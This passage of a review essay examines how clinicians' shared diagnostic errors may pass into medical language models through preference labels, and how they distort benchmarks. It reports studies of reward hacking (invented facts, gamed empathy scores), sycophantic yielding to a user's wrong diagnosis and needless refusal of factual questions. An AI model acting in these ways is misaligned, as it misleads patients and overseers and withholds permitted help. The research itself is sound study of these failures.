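One experiment outside medicine traced a shared bias from the labels into trained reward models. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained several reward models on the same 5,997 pairs of answers and changed only the labels. Some pairs differed in a single feature, such as headings or bulleted lists. For those pairs, the researchers added a constant to the difference in reward used to generate the label, just as the invented example adds 1.0 for the anchored answer. The reward models learned between a third and a little over half of the bias added for headings and lists.

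The researchers then trained language models against eight altered reward models and one unaltered one, each from six starting points, for 54 training runs in total. Before the runs, they predicted whether each feature would become more or less common. They excluded two of the altered reward models because answers became extremely long. For the other six, they made 20 predictions that were the same for every starting point, and all 20 were correct.

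This is good evidence that a shared bias in preference labels can affect a language model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence about clinicians, because the model was small (1.7 billion parameters), the planted biases were large, and a heading is easier to detect than a diagnosis accepted too early. The size of the effect also warrants caution. The researchers used a penalty weight of only 0.005, and after 200 training steps the model had moved about a fifth to a quarter as far as the formula for perfect training implies.

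### When the reward rises and quality does not

The wider problem is over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while the quality of the answers stalls or falls. The 2026 review *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* credits Gao and colleagues with showing that the gap between reward and quality grows predictably as training continues. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the process, but helps less each time. If the new reviewers share the old reviewers' error, there is no reason to expect their feedback to remove it.

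A reward model can look sound before it is used for training and still lead the language model to give more bad answers. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to one question. The original model gives a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time. The reward model ranks the good answer above the mediocre one, so it appears to work on nearly everything the model writes. But it gives the bad answer the highest reward, so training makes that answer more common.

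In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the gain in reward during training reflected a gain in quality. They used two larger reward models as the standard of quality and checked them against other language models. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in reward had no matching gain in quality. In one run, this share rose from 7% after 50 steps to 39% after 600. Quality levelled off but did not collapse, which they attribute to the penalty for moving away from the original model.

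The language models learned different behaviours depending on the reward model. One reward model favoured confident details, and language models trained against it invented facts about non-existent studies, laws or companies in 97–100% of test questions, up from 83–95%. The other favoured signs of diligence, and language models trained against it left 67–98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. Both reward models had learned from the same pool of preference data, so the labels cannot be the only reason for the difference.

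Neither reward model gave extra reward for agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion, but neither penalised it much, and the behaviour stayed about as common as before. This suggests that if reviewers prefer answers that accept the first diagnosis, training should make such answers more common. If reviewers only fail to notice that an answer omits an embolism, such omissions should remain about as common. This is an inference from experiments on general questions, and no one appears to have tested it with clinicians' labels.

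Quality can also fall sharply. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model's reward rose during training while its accuracy on 320 unseen examples dropped by 43 percentage points. Its answers became longer, with more citations and more legal jargon.

Developers of medical models have seen smaller problems of this kind. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), a model added rare diseases to every case and gave diagnoses vague enough to match many conditions. The model in *Doctor-R1* (2025) repeated empathetic statements to raise its empathy score. Both projects trained on scores rather than preference labels, so they show how medical models exploit a flawed reward but provide no evidence about clinicians' shared errors.

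A developer who knows about a bias can try to subtract it from the reward. Length is an obvious candidate because preferred answers in both clinician datasets tended to be longer. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested a length penalty on a general language model in *Reward Bias Substitution*. The penalty shortened answers as intended, but it also made the model overconfident and less accurate on open factual questions. Neither problem occurred without the penalty. The researchers also reviewed 30 published attempts to remove biases from preference training and found that none provided enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating or strengthening another.

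They recommend checking the trained model's answers for several biases at once, because testing the reward model on a fixed set of answers cannot reveal this kind of substitution. A penalty for accepting the diagnosis in a case summary would carry the same risk. It might reduce anchoring, or it might teach the model to suggest pulmonary embolism to every breathless patient.

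## Whether trained models show the same errors, and where they come from

Many medical language models make reasoning errors similar to clinicians' errors, as we would expect if they learned them from clinicians' labels. But models could also learn these errors from textbooks and case reports, or from training that rewards agreement with the user, so finding an error in a model does not show that it came from the labels.

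### Tests on older models

Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence*, wrote two versions of a short case for each of ten biases. The two versions contained the same facts but differed in wording or order. GPT-4 answered each version as 500 invented clinicians, who varied in specialty, experience, gender and location.

| Bias | Difference between the versions | GPT-4's answers |
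|---|---|---|
| Framing | Lung surgery described by survival or by mortality | 75% and 12% recommended surgery |
| Primacy | Case opens with coughing up blood or with chronic lung disease | 100% and 26% listed pulmonary embolism |
| Hindsight | Patient later died or recovered | 85% and 0% called the same treatment inappropriate |
| Base-rate neglect | Screened disease is common or rare | 94% and 93% allowed for false positives |

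In *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, Petrova (2025) reports that GPT-4 showed bias in nine of ten tests. The biases were generally larger than in earlier studies of practising clinicians. For framing, the gap was 63 points, compared with 34 among physicians. The primacy test, which changes only what comes first, is the closest of the ten to anchoring.

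The comparison with physicians probably exaggerates the difference. All 500 simulated clinicians were GPT-4, and their invented characteristics barely affected the answers. A single model that leans slightly towards surgery may recommend it nearly every time, whereas real doctors start from different opinions, so the same small nudge changes only some of their minds. The study also tested each bias with only one pair of cases. Its other model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, showed no framing effect and was biased in the opposite direction on some tests.

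In a follow-up, *Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases*, Wang and Redelmeier (2025) told a GPT model to keep cognitive biases in mind. Its answers became 50% longer and discussed biases more than 100 times as often, but overall bias fell by only 6.9%. Courses for clinicians have similarly taught them to talk about bias without clearly improving their diagnoses.

*Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models* (2024) introduced the other early test, BiasMedQA, which adds a misleading cue to each of 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam. In the published version, *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models*, GPT-4 scored 72.7% without the cues and lost an average of 5.1 points with them, while Llama 2 70B lost 20.1 points. PMC-LLaMA, a model specialised in medicine, lost 9.6 points, but it scored only 33.4% without the cues,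 so its score had little room to fall.

Newer models know more medicine but are not always harder to mislead. In *HALF* (2025), o4-mini scored 92.5% on the same questions and lost only 1.9 points on average. DeepSeek V3 lost 25 points when the cue suggested that a wrong diagnosis was common, and GPT-4.1 lost 9. Some of this may be sensible reasoning from bad information, which was Norman's objection to the experiments on students. Martínez and Martínez note that accurate figures for how common a disease is can be a useful starting point for a diagnosis.

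### The opening complaint and later findings

In more recent tests, models gather information during a consultation. In *CLIMB*, Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) created simulated patients with two equally serious conditions and ran each consultation twice, opening with the findings of one condition the first time and the other the second. GPT-5.6 identified the condition whose findings came first about twice as often as the other one. Since each condition came first once, the gap can't be explained simply by one being easier to recognise.

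GPT-5.6 chose its own questions, so part of the gap may come from confirmation bias in what it asked. But in a related experiment, it also missed conditions when it had the complete record, from which a simple statistical classifier identified most pairs of conditions. Making the model continue for 20 questions did not help much either. It found an average of 1.3 of the two conditions, and the extra questions mostly added wrong diagnoses. Like the residents who thought for longer and still chose the misleading diagnosis, the model could stay anchored even when it did not stop early.

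Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, had six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate a patient's urgency at five points in a conversation with a triage nurse. The ratings hardly improved after the first four turns, which contain the patient's main complaint. In a further test on 50 conversations, the models could wait before committing to a rating. Agreement with the correct ratings was measured by a kappa that penalises large errors more heavily, and the best model scored 0.295. Three expert clinicians tended to wait longer and scored 0.89 to 0.94.

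Anchoring is a doubtful name for this error, because the models relied too heavily on the main complaint wherever it appeared in the conversation. Moving it from the start to the end did not change their final scores. Shuffling all the turns did change the scores, but it may also have made the conversations harder to follow.

In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 20 blood-cancer cases. The models requested test results over three rounds and gave a diagnosis in each. Of 323 first diagnoses that were wrong or only partly correct, 212 (65.6%) were still not fully correct in the last round, which the researchers interpret as anchoring.

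That figure overestimates anchoring, because the last round required a more specific diagnosis. Of the 307 diagnoses that were correct in the first round, 156 also lost full credit by the third. In one case, models rightly changed their diagnosis from a bone marrow disorder to acute leukaemia but received only partial credit because they left out details of the subtype. When the researchers examined the written reasoning of 17 models, they found errors in 8.8% of 1,008 evaluations, most often anchoring, premature closure or ending the search for information too soon. This rate may be too low, since a model can anchor without showing it in writing.

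### Answering when no option is correct

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from 495 multiple-choice questions and mixed them with 495 intact ones. Half came from a US exam collection (MedQA) and half from an African one (AfriMed-QA). The prompt allowed the models to abstain, but they chose an answer to 53–82% of the questions that had no correct option.

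The researchers then added a safety instruction to abstain unless one option was clearly correct. They also tested the models on 861 HealthBench conversations and on 191 questions from HealthBench Professional that physicians had written to provoke unsafe answers. For these, the safety instruction was to recommend immediate care in a possible emergency and to express uncertainty when the models lacked information.

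| Premature closure, without → with the safety instruction | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Grok 3 | DeepSeek R1 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, correct option removed | 55% → 48% | 64% → 42% | 75% → 29% | 78% → 53% | 81% → 65% |
| AfriMed-QA, correct option removed | 53% → 45% | 68% → 47% | 73% → 34% | 74% → 48% | 82% → 66% |
| HealthBench | 34% → 28% | 21% → 16% | 24% → 16% | 45% → 38% | 25% → 19% |
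| Provocative questions | 77% → 62% | 74% → 54% | 90% → 76% | 91% → 82% | 59% → 51% |

The instruction helped every model on every test. Grok 3 improved most on the exam questions, but it also answered fewer of the intact ones correctly. The other four models lost an average of only one point on the intact questions, which suggests that much of their readiness to answer is a default that an instruction can change.

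On HealthBench, the models handled obvious danger much better than missing information. They gave advice without suitable escalation in 5–36% of cases where physicians had marked the conversation as potentially urgent but short of detail. When a conversation lacked detail but seemed low-risk, they answered without asking for more information in 73–96% of cases.

One of the provocative questions described a five-year-old with fever and clear signs of appendicitis, and asked for notes discharging the child on oral antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed the plan whether or not they were given the safety instruction. Some of their answers endorsed it even while naming appendicitis as the most likely diagnosis.

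Handler and colleagues define premature closure more broadly than researchers on diagnosis do. A model that picks the least bad of the remaining options may have considered them all carefully, in which case its mistake is a failure to abstain. No clinicians took the same tests, so the results don't show whether models do worse than doctors. GPT-5.4 graded the open-ended answers, including its own, and had the lowest rate of premature closure on HealthBench. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, agreed with it fairly well (kappa 0.685), but was also one of the models tested.

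### When a clinician or patient suggests the diagnosis

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) at Stanford and Microsoft studied how models respond to a clinician's opinion. They tested eight models on 61 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, running some models at several reasoning settings, for 21 versions in total. Each version diagnosed every case alone and again after seeing a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps. The prompt told it to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

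When the clinician's list was sound, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often than when they worked alone. When the researchers removed the correct diagnosis from the list and substituted poor next steps, the models included that diagnosis 5.4 points less often. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely fell.

On these averages, a model would benefit from reading the clinician's list if the list contained the correct diagnosis more than about 21% of the time (5.4 ÷ (20.4 + 5.4)). Using the clinician's list is therefore not an error in itself. But much of the gain may come from copying, and a model that repeats the clinician's diagnosis adds nothing. The list made the models worse when the clinician had missed the diagnosis, which is when an independent opinion is most valuable.

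Physicians rated some of the poor next steps as potentially fatal. On average, models repeated 32% of these at least once in 20 attempts, but only 5% in more than half of the attempts. Keeping only the recommendations that recur across most attempts would therefore remove most of the dangerous ones, but also about a fifth of the helpful steps.

Lopez and colleagues then had a simulated clinician argue with the models. GPT-4o gave up a wrong diagnosis every time the clinician argued for the right one, but it also gave up a right diagnosis 97% of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. The GPT-5 versions that reasoned before answering changed their diagnoses much less often, giving up wrong ones 26–28% of the time and right ones 6–7% of the time. Making a model less suggestible can therefore also make it harder to correct.

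Real clinicians' opinions had a similar effect. The researchers tested 92 sets of diagnoses and next steps, written by 28 clinicians for six other cases, on GPT-4o alone. For the 67 sets without serious omissions, the share of GPT-4o's answers that had at least three diagnoses in common with the clinician's rose from 8.3% to 79.4%.

A patient's opinion can mislead a model too. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, simulated patients who firmly believed a wrong explanation of their symptoms. The accuracy of six older models fell by 7 to 39 points. Having a separate reasoning model make the diagnosis from the finished conversation recovered much of the loss. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that most real patients are less insistent, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use.

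### Four possible sources

These tests show how models behave, but not which stage of training caused that behavior. At least four explanations are plausible, and they predict different results.

| Possible source | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Medical text in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training | The error appears before any feedback and persists when developers change the later training data |
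| Clinicians' feedback | The error grows after training on clinicians' labels, in the same direction as those clinicians' own mistakes |
| General training to please the user | The error follows whatever opinion the user states and shrinks when the user states none |
| Wording of the test | The error shrinks or reverses when researchers reword a case without changing the facts |

The most direct evidence that such errors come from pretraining is from outside medicine. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, trained two pretrained models separately on two sets of instructions and answers, then measured 32 cognitive biases, including anchoring on an irrelevant number. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. On a measure of how well the groups separated, where 1 is perfect, grouping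 by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028.

Both scores are low, and the later training still mattered. In one test of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, one model's score rose from −0.03 before instruction training to 0.50 after it, on a scale from −1 to 1. Pretraining may therefore influence which biases a model develops, while later training determines how strongly they appear. The models were small, and the experiment involved no preference labels or clinicians.

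Medical text could also produce something like availability bias. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* defines this bias in models as favouring a diagnosis because it is familiar or probably over-represented in the training data. Its example is a model that diagnoses breast cancer in a young woman with a mobile lump, although a benign growth is far more common at that age. But this definition includes an assumed cause, and to test that cause a researcher would have to count how often the training texts mention each disease.

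Training models to please users plausibly explains the errors in studies where a clinician or patient suggests a diagnosis. Lopez and colleagues blame training designed for consumers, though they did not test this. A tendency to please explains the errors in the *CLIMB* consultations less well, because the simulated patient there offered findings but no opinion for the model to agree with. Braitsch and colleagues suggest that models also err because they learn mostly from complete cases and so get little practice in deciding what to ask next.

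The wording of a test case also affects models' diagnoses. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) retold 1,000 exam cases in different voices while keeping the clinical facts the same. In one case, 8 of 11 models diagnosed Pick's disease from the clinical version, but 8 of 11 diagnosed Lewy body dementia from a version that emphasised the patient's culture. Larger models were more accurate overall but no less affected by the change in voice. Testing a model on a single version of a case can therefore misrepresent its bias.

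The evidence that these errors come from clinicians' feedback is the least direct. Reward models can learn an error that labellers share, and clinicians do make such errors, but some of the results suggest another source. In the triage study, the models relied too heavily on the main complaint, but the expert clinicians did not. On HealthBench, physicians had marked the conversations that needed more information, and models answered anyway. These physicians evidently recognised the problem when they considered it directly. Other reviewers might still prefer the more decisive of two answers, so this does not rule out preference labels as a source.

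### An experiment that could identify the cause

No published study appears to have measured these errors in a medical model before and after clinician feedback, or to have deliberately varied reviewers' bias. Some studies come close. Lyu and colleagues trained a model with clinicians' help but measured its overall score, not its reasoning errors. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training medical models that read images. When the preferred answers were reference answers, the models exploited differences in style and became better at predicting preferences but no more accurate clinically. The study did not examine labelers' errors.

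A direct experiment would use about 6,000 pairs of answers to cases in which a later test had confirmed the diagnosis. Each case would open with a suggested diagnosis, such as "probable flare-up", and the suggestion would be wrong in half of the cases. One answer in each pair would accept the suggestion and the other would question it. Researchers would randomly assign clinicians to label the pairs with the suggestion either visible or hidden in the case text. The model would always receive the full text, so any difference between the two sets of labels would come from the clinicians' exposure to the suggestion.

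The researchers would then train copies of one model on four sets of labels:

- labels from clinicians who saw the suggestion
- labels from clinicians who did not see it
- the second set again, with enough labels flipped at random to match the first set's error rate
- labels taken from the confirmed diagnoses

They would give one copy no feedback and train another on ordinary users' preferences about non-medical questions. All six copies would then diagnose new cases involving other diseases. The suggestion would come from the user, come from a case note, or be absent, and each case would be worded in several ways.

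If the model learns anchoring from clinicians' feedback, the copy trained on the first set should accept wrong suggestions more often than the copies trained on the second and third. If pretraining is the main source, the copy without feedback should accept them about as often as the rest. Training to please users should raise the rate in the copy trained on ordinary preferences, mainly when the suggestion comes from the user. If the wording is responsible, the results should differ between versions of the same case.

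The experiment is large but feasible. Each copy would need about 1,400 test cases to give the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong acceptances from 30% to 35%. The researchers would also need to repeat the training several times, because Itzhak and colleagues found that biases varied between otherwise identical runs. Labelling 6,000 pairs twice would take roughly 1,100 hours at the pace of the physicians who worked for Lyu and colleagues.

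A cheaper first step would be to add the error to the labels deliberately, without using clinicians, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues did with headings and lists. That would show whether a model can learn anchoring from labels, but only the experiment with real clinicians could show whether their anchoring is strong enough for a model to learn it.

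## How shared errors distort medical benchmarks

Many medical benchmarks score models against answers or criteria that clinicians wrote, whereas the experiment proposed above would score every model against confirmed diagnoses. If those clinicians make the same error as the clinicians who labelled the training data, a model that learned the error will score higher because of it.

### A worked example

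Suppose a benchmark has 100 cases of breathlessness. In 10 of them, the patient had a pulmonary embolism, but the case summary mentioned a "probable flare-up" of heart failure, and the physicians who wrote the answer key accepted that diagnosis. Model A usually accepts the diagnosis in a summary, and model B usually questions it. They do equally well on the other 90 cases, where the answer key is correct.

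| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 90 correctly keyed cases | 81 | 81 |
| Says "flare-up" in the 10 wrongly keyed cases, matching the key | 9 | 1 |
| Finds the embolism in those 10 cases | 1 | 9 |
| Benchmark score | 90% | 82% |
| Patients correctly diagnosed | 82% | 90% |

A scores eight points higher than B on the benchmark, although B is right about eight more patients. To match A's score, B would have to get 89 of the other 90 cases right. It would then be right about 98 patients, compared with A's 82.

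Random errors in the key do much less harm. If the 10 wrong answers were unrelated slips, such as mistyped letters, both models would lose about the same number of points.

A rubric can have the same effect. Of the lung specialist's two answers, A accepts heart failure and discusses the diuretic, while B says a doctor should rule out a clot today. A specialist who has anchored on heart failure might award 8 points for naming it as the likely cause and 6 for advice on the diuretic, and deduct 5 for alarming the patient with unlikely diagnoses. A scores 14 out of 14, or 1.0, and B scores −5 out of 14, or −0.36. A colleague who had thought of a clot might award 10 points for urging a check for one that day and 6 for advice on the diuretic. Under that rubric, A scores 0.38 and B scores 0.63.

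### Errors in published answer keys

Researchers can't easily establish how often this happens, because they mostly look for mistakes where models or clinicians disagree with the answer key. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) used 319 questions from MedQA, a collection of US exam questions. GPT-4 had got 80% of them wrong according to the key. Two practising clinicians, who could search online and spent a median of 29 minutes per question, agreed with the key only 50.7% to 58.8% of the time. On 97 questions, neither clinician chose the key's answer.

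The paper leaves open whether those 97 questions were hard, the answer key was wrong, or the clinicians were following British practice where the exam was based on American practice. Automation bias may also have played a role, because the clinicians also had to evaluate GPT-4's answers, most of which were wrong according to the key.

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave 12 models 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks. All 12 models missed 107 of the questions, and at least eight models chose the same alternative answer on 94 of these. The researchers then used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, to check the answer key. It flagged the keyed answer as wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107 questions, and for 60 of another 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed. Removing all 125 flagged questions did not change the ranking of the 12 models.

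This is fairly reassuring about rankings. A question that every model misses lowers every score equally, so only the 60 disputed questions could have favoured one model over another, and they evidently did not do so by enough to matter. But the check could not find errors that the answer key shares with all 12 models, because it did not cover the 1,448 questions that every model answered "correctly". Nananukul and Kejriwal also warn that models trained on overlapping web text can share mistakes, so some of the 125 keyed answers may have been right.

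Answer keys also go out of date. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) asked six medical experts to judge models' answers to exam questions that the researchers had made open-ended. In 167 of 1,200 samples, the experts rejected the question as unclear, poor or outdated. Removing the answer options may have made some questions unclear. Outdated knowledge is a likely source of shared error, since doctors who trained in the same years learned the same facts.

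The best evidence of harm comes from MedCalc-Bench, which asks models to calculate medical scores, such as a patient's risk of stroke, from clinical notes. Software produced its answer key, with GPT-4 extracting the findings and scripts doing the arithmetic. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) estimates that at least 27% of the 1,047 test answers were wrong or impossible to calculate from the note. Some of the errors pushed scores consistently in one direction. For example, one script counted the same finding twice in a coma score, which made the result too high.

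Ye and colleagues recalculated the answers with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and three physicians solved 50 of the most disputed questions without seeing the original or the new answers. The physicians agreed with the original answer on 10 questions and with the new one on 37. Leading models had scored 16 to 23 points too low under the original answers.

The researchers also trained two copies of a small model that differed only in their reference answers: one was rewarded for matching the original answers and the other for matching the new ones. Measured against the physicians' answers to 50 questions, both copies started at 28%. The first reached 38.4% and the second 51.9%. The gap would be smaller on typical questions, because these 50 were among the most disputed. On 887 test questions it was 8.7 points, and even that may overstate the second copy's advantage, since both copies were graded against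 the new answers. None of these errors came from a clinician's reasoning, but a model trained to match an answer key should learn a consistent error regardless of who made it.

### Where physicians split on HealthBench

HealthBench has rubrics instead of an answer key, and its physicians also marked whether sample answers met the 34 consensus criteria. In February 2026, Borgohain and Mariathas analysed the resulting 60,896 judgments to find out why physicians disagree. The judgments cover 29,511 cases, each one criterion applied to one answer. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, so their agreement beyond chance was low, with a kappa of about 0.36.

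Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variation in the marks into three parts.

| Source | Share of variation | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians are stricter than others on everything they grade |
| Criterion | 15.8% | Answers meet some criteria more often than others |
| Left over | 81.8% | Everything else, including differences between answers, differing views of the same answer, and slips |

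Physicians differed little in overall strictness. Excluding the votes of seven outlying physicians changed the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion affected whether an answer passed more than the physician did, but it explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

Physicians also disagreed about as often on conversations within their own specialty as on others. This is at most weak evidence against matching reviewers to diseases, because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the conversations that physician graded. They also measured agreement rather than accuracy, and a specialist can be right more often without agreeing more often with a colleague who is wrong.

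Borgohain and Mariathas treat the whole 81.8% as inconsistent judgment, which overstates the inconsistency. Their statistical model has no term for the individual answer, so the 81.8% also includes variance that arises because some answers meet a criterion and others do not. The split rate gives a better estimate. For yes-or-no marks, the variance between two graders of the same answer is half the rate at which they split, or about 0.11 here. The total variance is 0.18, so differing marks for the same answer account for roughly 60% of it.

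Missing information explains some of the splits. For 8,526 of the cases, HealthBench's physicians had separately recorded what kind of uncertainty the conversation contained.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases on which physicians split | Odds of a split compared with no uncertainty (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
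| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

Physicians split 28% of the time when context is missing and 13.2% of the time when there is no uncertainty. The odds of a split (splits divided by agreements) are therefore 0.39 and 0.15, a ratio of about 2.55. When medicine has no settled answer, physicians split no more than usual. But the type of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in splits.

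Physicians disagreed most often on the group of criteria about seeking context, in 30% of cases. A reviewer prone to premature closure might well approve an answer that should have asked another question, though the study did not test for this.

In 94.1% of the cases, there were only two physician graders per case, so nearly every split is one against one and does not show which view is more common. No physician graded the same case twice, so the researchers could not separate lasting differences of opinion from slips. Slips may be frequent. In a study cited by Borgohain and Mariathas, pathologists who reread borderline breast biopsies repeated their own first diagnosis only 53% of the time.

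### Errors that cause no disagreement

More graders and repeat gradings would overcome both limits. But all of these figures come from differences between judgments, so they cannot reveal an error that every physician makes. If every physician became equally quick to accept the diagnosis in a case summary, their average marks would change, but nothing in the analysis would show that they were making a mistake.

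A shared error can increase agreement between physicians while making their grades less accurate. Suppose two physicians grade 1,000 answers and each independently misjudges 10% of them. They disagree on 180. If 200 of the answers instead accept a misleading diagnosis of "probable flare-up" and both physicians wrongly pass all of them, they agree on those 200. With the same independent 10% error rate on the other 800, they disagree on 144. The disagreement rate falls from 18% to 14.4%, while each physician's error rate rises from 10% to 28%.

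The 13.4% split rate for cases of genuine medical uncertainty is therefore ambiguous. Physicians may have agreed on those cases because they all handled the uncertainty well, or because they had all learned the same bad habit.

Developers still tend to take agreement between raters as a sign of quality. Google Research, for example, cites higher agreement as evidence that its simpler scoring method gives a higher-quality signal. This is reasonable when the main worry is careless rating, but not when careful raters share an error.

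Selecting reviewers for agreement could worsen the problem. Lasik and colleagues compared their six experts on a small set of control questions, removed one as an outlier along with 184 annotations, and reported a kappa of 0.92 for the remaining five. The removed expert may have been careless, but the same procedure would also remove an expert who noticed a mistake that the other five had missed.

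### Model graders checked against clinicians

Developers also rely on agreement when they decide whether a model can grade answers in place of clinicians. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedQADE, a benchmark built from 3,800 German flashcard questions, each answered by five models. Ten physicians graded the answers, and all ten graded those for a core set of 200 questions.

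On that core set, the average physician agreed with the majority of the other nine at a kappa of 0.709. The best model grader, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the majority of all ten at 0.694. By this measure, it could replace one of the physicians with little loss. But a grader also scores higher on this kind of check when it repeats the majority's mistakes.

The flashcards may have produced some of the agreement, because the physicians and the model graders all had the flashcard's answer as guidance. If that answer was wrong, all ten physicians and every grader started from the same mistake, like the radiologists who reviewed the same suggested labels.

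The model graders also added problems. Physicians could decline to judge an answer, and they did so more often on hard questions (a median of 13.7%) than on easy ones (2.7%). Gemini 3 Flash never declined, so a developer who used it alone would lose this warning that a case needs another opinion. Four of the five models that graded their own answers passed them 8 to 16 percentage points more often than unrelated models did.

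In *MedHELM*, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) compared clinicians' scores with those of a jury of three language models on 56 test items. The intraclass correlation, which equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.47 between the jury and the clinicians and 0.43 among the clinicians themselves. They conclude that the jury is a valid stand-in for clinicians.

That conclusion is too strong. The clinicians' confidence interval (0.30 to 0.59) lies entirely within the jury's (0.10 to 0.69). BERTScore, a simple measure of how close an answer is in meaning to a reference text, also scored higher than the clinicians, at 0.44, but nobody would conclude that it judges medical advice better than they do. An average of three scores contains less random error than a single score, so the jury can agree with clinicians more than they agree with one another without having better judgment. Borgohain and Mariathas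 likewise attribute the result to greater consistency.

Agreement is better evidence when the task leaves little room for interpretation. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), a jury of ten models decided whether summaries of patients' records contained particular facts. Its agreement with the majority of seven physicians had a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. Anchoring on a diagnosis should hardly affect whether someone can find a fact in a summary, but it could easily affect which facts a physician considers important enough to check.

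A grader that works from a reference answer can also pass on errors in that answer. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave graders wrong reference answers to general-knowledge and science questions. When the wrong answer was plausible, GPT-5 still graded according to the reference in 98% to nearly 100% of cases. GPT-4o did so in only 77% to 90%, and it often rejected answers that matched the reference but conflicted with its own knowledge. Lee and colleagues count this as a failure because a grader is supposed to follow the reference. But when a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a grader that follows the key more closely also reproduces its errors more consistently.

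Giving a grader independent evidence can help it recognize correct answers when the reference is faulty. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 26 answers to general questions that human annotators considered correct but the benchmark had labeled wrong based on its references. Model graders that had only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34. With relevant facts retrieved from elsewhere, the averages rose to between 0.65 and 0.78. Most of the faulty references were incomplete rather than false, so this does not show how a grader would weigh good evidence against a plainly wrong reference.

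### Expert opinion and guidelines

Some critics want benchmarks to depend less on clinicians' opinions. Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, raise an objection similar to the one in *GAPS*, that HealthBench relies on expert opinion instead of stronger clinical evidence. They say this "risks codifying regional biases and individual clinician idiosyncrasies". According to *Medmarks*, HealthBench defines accuracy partly as "alignment with medical consensus", so an answer that rightly departs from the consensus could lose points. Mutisya and colleagues would link each criterion to a clinical guideline, record the guideline's version, and give more weight to criteria with better evidence.

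Regional biases are a more serious risk than individual quirks, because doctors in a region share them, while individual quirks should partly cancel out across 262 physicians. Mutisya and colleagues point to limited coverage of neglected tropical diseases and to criteria that do not match local guidelines, especially in Africa.

Physicians from many countries could also share a preference for caution. Bedi and colleagues say that HealthBench's rubrics reward exhaustive, risk-averse answers. Each warning a physician asks for may be sensible, but if most physicians ask for one more warning than patients need, the benchmark will favour models that warn too much.

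Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* describes a 2026 dispute over a Nature Medicine paper in which general models outscored specialist medical tools. OpenEvidence, which makes one of those tools, complained that HealthBench scored one of its answers 20% lower for lacking a particular email header. The company has an obvious interest in discrediting the test. But the paper's peer reviewers had separately objected to "an unavoidable epistemic circularity", because the benchmark, its scoring rules and the models share institutional origins. The researchers responded by adding a third test.

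There is still a good case for using expert opinion where guidelines give no answer. Guidelines mostly cover common decisions about one disease at a time. When a patient has three diseases, or leaves out a detail the decision depends on, someone has to judge what a good reply would say. Mutisya and colleagues seem to accept this, since their proposal keeps physicians involved and includes "contextual override logic" for departing from a guideline. Guidelines also contain some shared errors, because expert panels write them and they go out of date.

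Linking criteria to guidelines would also do little about anchoring. A reviewer who has settled on a diagnosis of heart failure will probably use the heart failure guideline, and each criterion will then have sound evidence behind it even if the diagnosis is wrong. The pulmonary embolism guideline can help only if the reviewer thinks of embolism. Linking should therefore work better against outdated or local knowledge than against premature closure.

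## Several reviewers per case

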